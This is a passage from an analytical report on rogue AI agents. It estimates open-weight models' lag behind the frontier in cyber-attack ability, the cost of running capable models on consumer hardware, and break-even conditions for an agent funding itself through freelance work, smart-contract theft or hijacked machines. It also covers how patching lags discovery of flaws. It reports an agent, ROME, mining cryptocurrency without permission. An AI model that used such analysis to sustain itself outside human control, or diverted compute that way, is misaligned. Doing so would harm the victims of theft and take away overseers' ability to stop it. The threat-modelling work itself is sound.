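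The second test used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it came out.

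AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper, in one case by a lot. The prices below are the ones that the models' own developers advertise.

| What the money bought | Closed model | Open-weight model |
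|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attempt on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5 on the tasks both could do reliably. An attacker who needs only those skills has little reason to use anything better. V4-Pro's attempts on the simulated network were cheap, but they didn't get very far.

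AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't follow a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI didn't try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The open-weight models had only matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. Two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's July results couldn't show how long open-weight models would take to match those jumps.

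### After the April jump

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a first indication a few days after Kimi K3 was announced. It reports joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

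Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, so by this measure open-weight models lagged by only about three months. But by July the strongest closed models completed the network in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 was far below that rate. The two institutes also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

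Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set of challenges. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects. If so, hacking ability may spread more slowly than general ability as long as those refusals hold.

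Kimi K3 soon lost the open-weight record to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. The estimate comes from an index of hacking ability that Barry's employer, Epoch AI, maintains.

Estimates of the lag are shorter for particular skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks on its own, which would put the lag for that skill at four or five months. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open releases look dangerous. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos Preview had set. Lambert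 thinks people exaggerated the danger of an open model at that level, so he has no obvious reason to overrate this one.

Meanwhile, the average closed-model attempt on The Last Ones rose from around step 11 with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to step 28.5 with the strongest models in July 2026. This fits AISI's earlier finding that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete has been doubling every few months. AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, got through this range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never got through it.

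GPT-6 Astra was already available in October 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability will be released for anyone to download between about February and May 2027. This projection rests on a short record, and a jump in ability this large might take longer to copy.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

The lag looks a little shorter across all kinds of tasks than it does for hacking. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. AISI found the hacking gap narrowing over roughly the same period.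 The two trends don't necessarily conflict, because the abilities are different, but the contrast is a good reason not to extrapolate either one very far.

Such figures may be too low for several reasons. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that it includes only models with enough public results, and that leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Developers can also tune a model, knowingly or not, to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

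A measured lag also describes the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. On the same index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model at the time scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long before GLM-5.2 a closed model first reached its level, and nobody could yet know how long open-weight models would take to get from 51 to 60. After a sudden jump at the frontier, the measured lag can stay short for a while even though the wait for the newest abilities has become longer.

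A rogue agent that uses a commercial service lags the frontier by the time between a model's completion and its public sale, plus any delay the provider's safeguards add, so none of these figures applies to it. The time from completion to sale is short for most models. Mythos Preview was an exception, because Anthropic initially gave it only to selected defenders.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

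Rogue agents have to pay for what they use, so a public ability may still be too expensive to be worth using. But prices have fallen very quickly. Epoch AI measured how fast the price of matching well-known models on six tests fell over about three years, up to early 2025. It fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Matching the original GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became about 40 times cheaper each year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 did considerably better on those questions for 12 cents per million.

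The fastest falls in cost came in the last year of the data, and Epoch is unsure whether they will continue, but even the slowest fall is large. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a damaging attack on the Firefox browser that GLM-5.3 carried out with about $1,000 of computing. If the cost of that ability falls ninefold in a year, the same attack will cost about $110, and if it falls fortyfold, about $25.

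A rogue agent's costs will probably fall a little more slowly than these prices. Newer models tend to write more, which offsets part of the saving on each token. Epoch AI has found that the average length of answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, grows about fivefold each year. The companies charging these prices also spread the cost of a server across many customers, which an agent hosting its own model couldn't do.

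### From a server to a gaming card

A model that runs on a home computer would give an agent many more places to run. Kimi K3 is too large for that. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), and Forkast puts its weights at 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card that costs under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 44 of these cards. An agent could rent or break into a server large enough for Kimi K3, but such machines are expensive and their owners tend to notice if someone else is using them. Home computers with good graphics cards are far more common, and few of their owners keep logs.

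Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card to match frontier performance. It first calculated the largest model that fits on the card along with some overhead and a working memory that grows with the length of the text. With weights compressed to about half a byte per parameter, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of around 40 billion parameters, about a seventieth of Kimi K3's total. Epoch then compared the best open models below that size with the best models of any kind.

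| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (which answers users prefer) | 12.4 months |

These lags are measured from the closed frontier. If the best open-weight model is three or four months behind, the hardware lag adds only another two to nine months, which is surprisingly short given how much smaller the models are.

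Epoch's estimate may be too short for the abilities that matter here. The data stop in August 2025, none of the four measures involves acting as an agent, and Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The estimate also allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text, and an agent carrying out a long attack has to keep track of much more. Epoch calculates that 20,000 tokens would raise the working memory from about 6.6 gigabytes to 15. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters instead of 40.

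On the other hand, small models can already do some of what a rogue agent needs. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself most often in the self-replication experiment, has 27 billion parameters, well under Epoch's limit of 40 billion. Its targets in that experiment were easy, and nobody has shown that it could do as well on a gaming card while handling a long task. But an agent that looks for badly maintained machines doesn't need a model as capable as Kimi K3.

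### One ability in four stages

The Last Ones is a convenient example because its results are public for several models. The ability here is completing all 32 steps of the attack without human help, starting from initial access to the network.

A closed model first completed the attack in April 2026. An open-weight model that had also done so became available at the end of July, when Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. It had completed the attack once in ten attempts before the release, TechInformed reports.

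Suppose the next stage, "cheap to rent", begins when a completed attack costs less than $50 in computing. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts and each attempt costs $46 (GLM-5.2's price, used here as a stand-in for Kimi K3's), a success costs $460 on average. That price has to fall about ninefold, which takes a year at the slowest rate in Epoch's data and about seven months at the fortyfold rate, so this stage would arrive between March and August 2027.

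In the last stage, the abilities run on a consumer device. Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months, counted from April 2026, puts this between October 2026 and April 2027. The lag is probably longer for long attacks than for exam questions, so doubling it seems safer.

| Stage | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier | April 2026 | Observed |
| Open-weight | End of July 2026 | Observed, in one attempt out of ten |
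| Cheap to rent | March to August 2027 | Projected from past price falls |
| Consumer device | April 2027 to April 2028 | Projected from twice Epoch's lag |

The projected dates could easily be wrong by a year, and they depend on each other. A model small enough for a gaming card would also be cheap to rent, so if one could complete the attack early, both stages would arrive together. A more reliable model would make each success cheaper even if token prices stayed the same, because it would need fewer attempts.

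### What could change the lags

The leaders' growing supply of chips is the most obvious factor that could lengthen the open-weight lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where the strongest open-weight models come from. If training budgets track chip supply, Pilz and colleagues' model implies that Chinese developers will fall further behind unless they compensate with better algorithms or distillation.

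Distillation is easier to obstruct than research. American companies could show less of their models' reasoning, look for customers who collect answers in bulk, or keep their strongest models off the market for longer. Keeping models private would lengthen the lag, but most defenders would have to do without those models too.

Open-weight developers may also stop publishing their weights. Epoch AI lists several of Alibaba's stronger Qwen models as available only through a paid service, though Alibaba publishes the weights of others. A developer that spends billions on training has a commercial reason to withhold its weights too. If every leading Chinese company did so, the open-weight lag could grow to years, since smaller groups would have to train comparable models on their own budgets.

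The lead could also disappear overnight if someone stole a frontier model's weights or a frontier company released them. Slower progress at the frontier would shorten the lead too, and Pilz and colleagues note that this could happen if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities. That would be a poor argument against caution, since others can't copy a dangerous ability that a leading developer never builds. They might still develop it themselves later, as training got cheaper.

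The hardware lag shortens as consumer cards gain memory and developers fit more ability into fewer parameters. It lengthens if useful attacks come to require more text and reasoning than a home computer can handle. Export controls on large chips would do little to lengthen it, because small models don't need those chips.

As the earlier derivation showed, a longer open-weight lag can only postpone the abilities that nobody has published yet, as long as models keep improving. If the lag for GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills were a year, downloadable models would reach that level in about October 2027 instead of that spring. Defenders would get five to eight more months, which could matter a great deal to anyone in the middle of replacing old software. But a longer lag wouldn't affect abilities that are already public. If Moonshot AI and Z.ai stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3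 would still be available to every rogue agent, probably at a lower price next year than this year.

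## When an agent can pay for itself

Even a free model costs money to run. A rogue agent is self-funding if it obtains at least as much money or computing power as it uses. If it isn't self-funding and nobody else pays for it, it will stop when its credit runs out, even if no defender notices it.

### The break-even condition

Suppose one copy of an agent makes n attempts a day to earn or steal something. A fraction s of the attempts succeed, and each success is worth v dollars. The agent keeps a share k of the takings after platforms, banks and police have blocked or seized the rest. Its daily costs are inference (I), hosting (H) and replacing lost copies. If defenders remove a fraction x of the copies each day and a new copy costs B to set up, replacement costs an average of xB per copy per day. The agent is self-funding if

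n × s × v × k ≥ I + H + xB.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives a similar condition, with fees for tools and transactions and the waste from failed attempts as separate costs.

If inference is the only cost and the agent keeps everything it makes, it breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the payoff. With a payoff of $200, it has to succeed 10% of the time if an attempt costs $20, but only 1% of the time if an attempt costs $2. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time loses $10 per attempt on average at the higher price and makes $8 at the lower one. A tenfold price drop takes only a little over a year even at ninefold a year, the slowest rate of decline Epoch AI measured. Falling prices can therefore lower the danger threshold for self-funding without anyone building a better model.

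The other costs raise the success rate an agent needs to break even. Suppose an agent makes ten $2 attempts a day, pays $10 a day for hosting and keeps half of what it takes. Defenders remove 5% of copies a day, and a new copy costs $40. Its daily costs are $32 and it keeps $100 from each success, so it needs to succeed in 3.2% of attempts instead of 1%.

To multiply, agents have to earn more than they need to break even. At a 3.2% success rate, the agents in the example can replace lost copies but can't add any. At 4%, each copy makes $8 a day more than it costs, enough to pay for another copy every five days. An agent at 3.2% would also need savings, because it has about a 4% chance of going ten days without a success, and by then it has spent about $300 on inference and hosting.

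### Freelance work

The $200 payoff is a realistic price for a small job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Most were past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. The median project had cost $200 and taken a professional 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

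In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work for 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. The share by value was lower because Manus mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. Its earnings would have averaged about $7 per attempt, including failures. At that rate, an agent that spent less than $7 on inference per attempt could already have covered that cost if it had found a buyer for every piece of passing work.

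The success rate has since risen a lot. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If the 41.3% rate applied to $200 projects, an agent could spend up to $82 on each attempt and still break even. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so $82 would buy about two million, or somewhat fewer after paying to read the client's files. That is probably more than enough for most jobs of this size.

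Considering only the quality of the work and the price of inference, frontier models can probably already earn enough from small freelance jobs to cover their inference bills. Open-weight models would reach that point around March 2027 if they trail the frontier by the average four months, though a jump this large may take longer to copy.

But the index leaves out much of what a freelancer does to get paid. The agents didn't have to find a client, win the job or collect the money, and the researchers excluded projects that required talking to the client. The freelancers they recruited had done an average of 89 earlier jobs, a record that a new account would lack. A freelancer who disappoints six out of ten clients also won't keep getting hired. An agent could avoid this by delivering only the work it expected to pass, but Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that many failures came from agents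 being unable to check their own work.

### Running a business

Experiments in which agents run whole businesses test some of these missing parts. In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put Claudius, an agent based on a Claude model, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. The researchers then gave it newer models and better tools, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after these changes.

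Claudius still depended heavily on people, who stocked the shelves, checked its purchases and got it out of bad deals. The researchers added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the vending business that "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Agents have done less well in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, with unreliable suppliers and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, and reports that even the top models make only a small fraction of that. In an August 2026 test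 in which three agents competed with one another, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, at $11,182 (Vending Times, 2026, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*). Because of the competition, the two figures aren't directly comparable. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents it tested did worse than a simple rule-based program.

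Andon Labs' real shops have struggled too. An agent called Luna started a store in San Francisco with $100,000. Five months later it had $60,000 left, and the store's revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In Stockholm, an agent called Mona has run a café since mid-April. AJC's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs. Setup costs don't explain the café's later results. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

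These token bills alone matched or exceeded revenue, before any rent or wages, though a rogue agent wouldn't need to open a café and could use a cheaper model. Andon Labs also tried a business that didn't handle physical goods: four AI-run radio stations, which together earned a few hundred dollars in about six months. The only real sponsorship deal was worth $45, according to Barrett Media's *Andon Labs experiment* (2026).

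In all of these experiments, finding enough customers seems at least as hard as doing the work.

### Theft

An agent that steals money doesn't need customers to pay for itself. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study with Anthropic of how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Because the code is public and the contract itself holds the money, researchers can measure how much an attacker could steal by exploiting a flaw. The team ran every attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain and took no real money.

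The researchers first gave ten models 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. To rule out memorized attacks, they looked separately at the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced working attacks on 19 of these, a little over half, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value. The total leaves out the cost of finding vulnerable contracts, because every contract in the set was already known to be vulnerable.

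The second experiment included that cost. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scanned 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 in tradable funds. The two models found the same number of exploitable flaws.

| GPT-5's scan of 2,849 contracts | |
|---|---|
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Exploitable flaws found | 2 |
| Simulated takings | $3,694 |
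| Profit | $218, or $109 per flaw |

GPT-5 succeeded on 0.070% of contracts and needed 0.066% to break even. It would have lost money if anyone had blocked or recovered more than 6% of its takings.

That margin would probably not have survived outside the simulation, because other people exploited both flaws. An independent hacker recovered the money at risk from one contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the other contract, a thief drained about $1,000 from it. Losing the money from either contract would have turned the profit into a loss. Targets were also limited, since the contracts came from six months of launches on a single blockchain. Even if an agent had taken the money from both, $218 every six months would hardly pay for a server.

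But costs are falling. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker could skip many hopeless contracts by choosing targets more carefully. If the same scan cost a tenth as much, the profit would be $3,346, about fifteen times higher. The two models are also more than a year old, and newer ones would presumably find more flaws, unless someone had already fixed them.

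Smart contracts are an unusually convenient target because a successful attack yields money directly. An agent that steals a company's files still has to find a buyer or persuade the victim to pay, which lowers the success rate and the share of the proceeds it keeps.

### Computing power taken without permission

An agent can also run on computing power that somebody else pays for. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that ROME, an agent they were training, had mined cryptocurrency without permission. (Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for new coins.) *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training system, in which the agent carried out long tasks in closed environments. The incident is evidence that an agent may divert computing power it already has access to, but not that an agent can pay for itself. The developers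 were paying for the chips, and nobody has reported that ROME spent any coins on its own upkeep.

An agent that rented chips to mine cryptocurrency would usually lose money, because miners compete until new coins are worth little more than the hardware and electricity needed to produce them. On a hijacked machine, the owner pays for both, so even a small return is profit for the agent.

Running the agent's own model on the machine could be worth much more, because it removes most of the costs in the inequality. The main remaining cost is getting the next machine. Suppose breaking into a suitable machine costs $50 on average and the agent can make 20 attempts a day from it. If it keeps the machine for ten days, the break-in adds 25 cents to the cost of each attempt. If each success pays $200, the agent needs a success rate of 0.125% to cover that cost.

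But if the owner notices after one day, each attempt costs $2.50 and the required rate is 1.25%, which is worse than paying $2 for inference. The economics therefore depend on how quickly owners notice and how many poorly guarded machines can run a capable enough model.

### What the frontier lead does to each kind of income

Better and cheaper frontier models reduce what a rogue agent can earn from honest work. Few clients will keep paying $200 for a job once a legitimate company can do it with a frontier model for $20. Mazeika and colleagues measure this fall in price as "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of completing all the projects in their study falls when clients can choose the cheapest acceptable method, human or AI. Autoflation was close to zero in October 2025, when agents could do almost none of the work.

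In a competitive market, the price of a job falls towards the cheapest supplier's cost per successful job. A rogue agent can support itself through honest work only if its own cost is at or below that price, and it will usually be competing against companies with better models, larger servers and established customers. As those companies cut their costs, the agent has to match a lower price, so the frontier lead makes honest income harder to earn as a side effect. This protection takes time, because some clients will go on paying the old price for a while. It is also weaker for simple jobs that a cheap open-weight model does as well as an expensive one.

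Cheaper AI doesn't reduce the payoff from theft in the same way, because the amount of money in a victim's account doesn't depend on the price of tokens. The examples so far show how much the three kinds of income differ as a result.

| Situation | Payoff | Cost of an attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 | $20 | 10% |
| Honest work, after AI and the price of the work both become ten times cheaper | $20 | $2 | 10% |
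| Theft, after AI becomes ten times cheaper | $200 | $2 | 1% |
| Theft from a hijacked machine that lasts ten days | $200 | $0.25 | 0.125% |

Defenders can still make theft less likely to succeed. A developer can scan a smart contract before launch for the same $1.22 that an attacker would pay, and with a better model. But the scan helps only if someone runs it. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of one of the two vulnerable contracts and received no reply, and they found no way to contact the developer of the other. Better frontier models would not have protected the money in those contracts unless someone from outside stepped in, as happened with one of them.

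The capability lead also protects computers from hijacking only where defenders use it. A cloud company with good monitoring may lose control of a machine for an hour, but the owner of a home computer may not notice a hijacking for months, however good the best AI is at detecting intruders.

### Identity checks, frozen payments and competitors

Many platforms require identity documents, which an agent doesn't have. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists identity checks and bans on automated accounts among the main barriers to long-term operation. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, a post by samiopenlife on an AI agent's blog, describes five sales channels that all failed within 40 days. One platform suspended the account, another stopped accepting the agent's access key, and the marketplaces for agents produced no work. A less scrupulous agent could use stolen identities or pay people to open accounts,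 and platforms already exist on which agents can hire humans. That costs money, and each account can disappear at any time, so the checks mainly make self-funding more expensive rather than impossible.

Banks can freeze accounts, but an agent can hold cryptocurrency in a wallet that it controls with a secret key. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that nobody can disable such a wallet at the network level, and that some AI and cloud services already take cryptocurrency. The agent might therefore never need a bank, but it would depend on those sellers, and there are far fewer of them than banks. If governments required them to check their customers, the agent could be unable to buy a server even if it had plenty of money.

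Fraud detection lowers the agent's success rate and the share of the takings it keeps. In the simple example, stopping nine out of ten otherwise successful frauds would raise the break-even success rate from 1% to 10%. Defenders with better AI should be good at this kind of detection, but a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt would cancel its effect.

Competition from human criminals may be the most underrated obstacle. They can use the same models, have real identities and already know how to launder money. If they scan every new contract as soon as it appears, a rogue agent will find little left to steal. An agent that costs $32 a day can survive on takings of $40 a day, which a thief working by hand might not bother with. That advantage is much weaker against a thief who runs a few hundred agents, each of which can collect $40 a day. Such competition would push takings down towards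 the cost of computing, and an agent that also has to pay for false identities and replacement servers would be among the first to run out of money.

Thieves could also rob the agent itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that people could use hidden instructions to trick an agent into sending them its money. A rogue agent couldn't report such a theft to the police. Claudius's customers used less technical means to get bargains from it.

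### Has any agent supported itself?

No AI agent is publicly known to have paid all of its own running costs for a sustained period without human help. Several projects claim to have come close, and checking who pays for the servers is a useful test of those claims.

The boldest claim is about Conway, open-source software for agents that hold cryptocurrency and pay their own bills. Its creator, Sigil Wen, introduced it with the rule that an agent stops existing if it can't pay. *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports that thousands of these agents were running autonomously by February and that they used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes as they competed for revenue. Wen has also reported buying more servers for the cloud service involved. These reports don't show that the agents earn enough from customers to cover their bills.

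By its own account, the agent behind samiopenlife had a budget of $30 a day and earned an average of about 63 cents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a developer's report that another agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. The paper also cites an operating cost of roughly a dollar an hour for the model MiniMax-M2.5, or $168 for a week of continuous running. Those figures suggest that an agent could just about break even in a good week, but they don't come from the same agent, and income from mass-produced blog posts could easily stop once the platform noticed.

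Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, has been far more successful. A BBC headline in 2025 called it a crypto millionaire. *Self-Sovereign Agent* treats it as only a partial case and notes that most projects of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty meme coins. A million dollars would pay for decades of inference at a dollar an hour. But nobody has shown that an agent like this could buy its own servers, keep its accounts open and hold on to its money if its developer walked away.

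## When an agent can carry out damaging cyberattacks

Stealing money and hijacking machines both start with breaking into somebody else's computers. An agent that can do this can also shut down a hospital or expose a government's personnel files, even if it earns nothing from doing so. How capable the agent has to be depends mostly on whose computers it attacks.

### The victim's protection sets the threshold

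The danger threshold for a cyberattack is the capability an agent needs to get past a particular victim's protection at the time of the attack. The best available protection raises that threshold only if the victim uses it. An attack counts as damaging here if it interrupts a service that people depend on, or if it steals, exposes or destroys something the owner can't easily replace.

A frontier lead can raise this threshold because defenders can use their better models to find flaws before rogue agents can. Suppose defenders find every flaw that a model of a given level could use, and a victim has fixed them d months after the frontier reaches that level. The victim's protection then matches the frontier of d months ago, D(t − d), while rogue agents have the frontier's abilities of L months ago, D(t − L). The victim is safe from them as long as d is shorter than L.

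Open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking ability by about four to seven months. A bank that takes two months to fix flaws stays ahead of agents running on open-weight models. A hospital that takes 14 months is exposed to each new batch of flaws for seven to ten months, and more batches arrive before it has fixed the first.

The condition gets stricter once a fix is public. The fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Ament, Edelman and Barry showed that AI can turn such fixes into working attacks. A lead of several months protects users from a flaw that only defenders know about, but after the fix comes out, users may have far less time than that to install it.

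### From a discovered flaw to a repaired machine

Finding a flaw doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Someone has to report it to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and the owner of each affected machine has to install it.

The best public record of the early steps comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with Mythos Preview. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco search their own products, and their repairs don't appear in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and publishes a ledger of its findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this ledger with Anthropic's own summary of it. The figures below are as of 2 November.

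| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude suggested a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
| Owners installed the fix on their machines | Unknown |

The largest drop comes before anyone outside the project hears about a flaw. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is limited by the number of people it has to check the findings. Cornelißen adds that Anthropic has confirmed some flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them.

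The next delay comes after reports reach the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger and 4,866 more that had reached maintainers but were not marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in unflattering comparisons, but the numbers are correct. Its count of fixes is lower than Anthropic's 629 because Anthropic also counts flaws that maintainers repaired without answering its report.

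Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported. On 22 May, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The repaired share doubled over the next five months, but Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three, so the number waiting for a fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Anyone who independently finds one of these unrepaired flaws can still exploit it.

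Part of the backlog may not be worth clearing. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, according to VulnCheck. They had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic puts the share of genuine flaws at 94%, but Cornelißen points out that this covers only the sixth or so that outside firms reviewed, and counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as genuine. Weak reports also delay repairs to serious flaws, since somebody has to read them all. Frontier models could do more of the checking and write more of the fixes, but maintainers who have just rejected many AI-written reports may be reluctant to let them.

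Careful checking before a report goes out seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that sends maintainers reproducible evidence with every report, and they have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. It also helps if the finder owns the software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers the company's work on its own systems, where it needed no volunteer's time or agreement. (An internal "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in public software, so the totals aren't directly comparable.)

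EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for its more serious findings, starting in January 2027. The short deadline puts pressure on maintainers, because attackers could read about any flaw that isn't fixed in time.

Installation is the hardest step to observe because no central record shows which of the world's computers have been updated. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers more flaws. A hospital with two IT staff that is already behind on updates will fall further behind if the number of updates doubles. Better discovery of flaws can therefore lengthen d for the victims who are already slowest to update.

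### WannaCry

The best-known failure at the installation step happened long before AI agents. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for a serious flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for years and built a tool to exploit it. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May, 59 days after the repair came out, a program called WannaCry began using the flaw to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding about $300 to release them.

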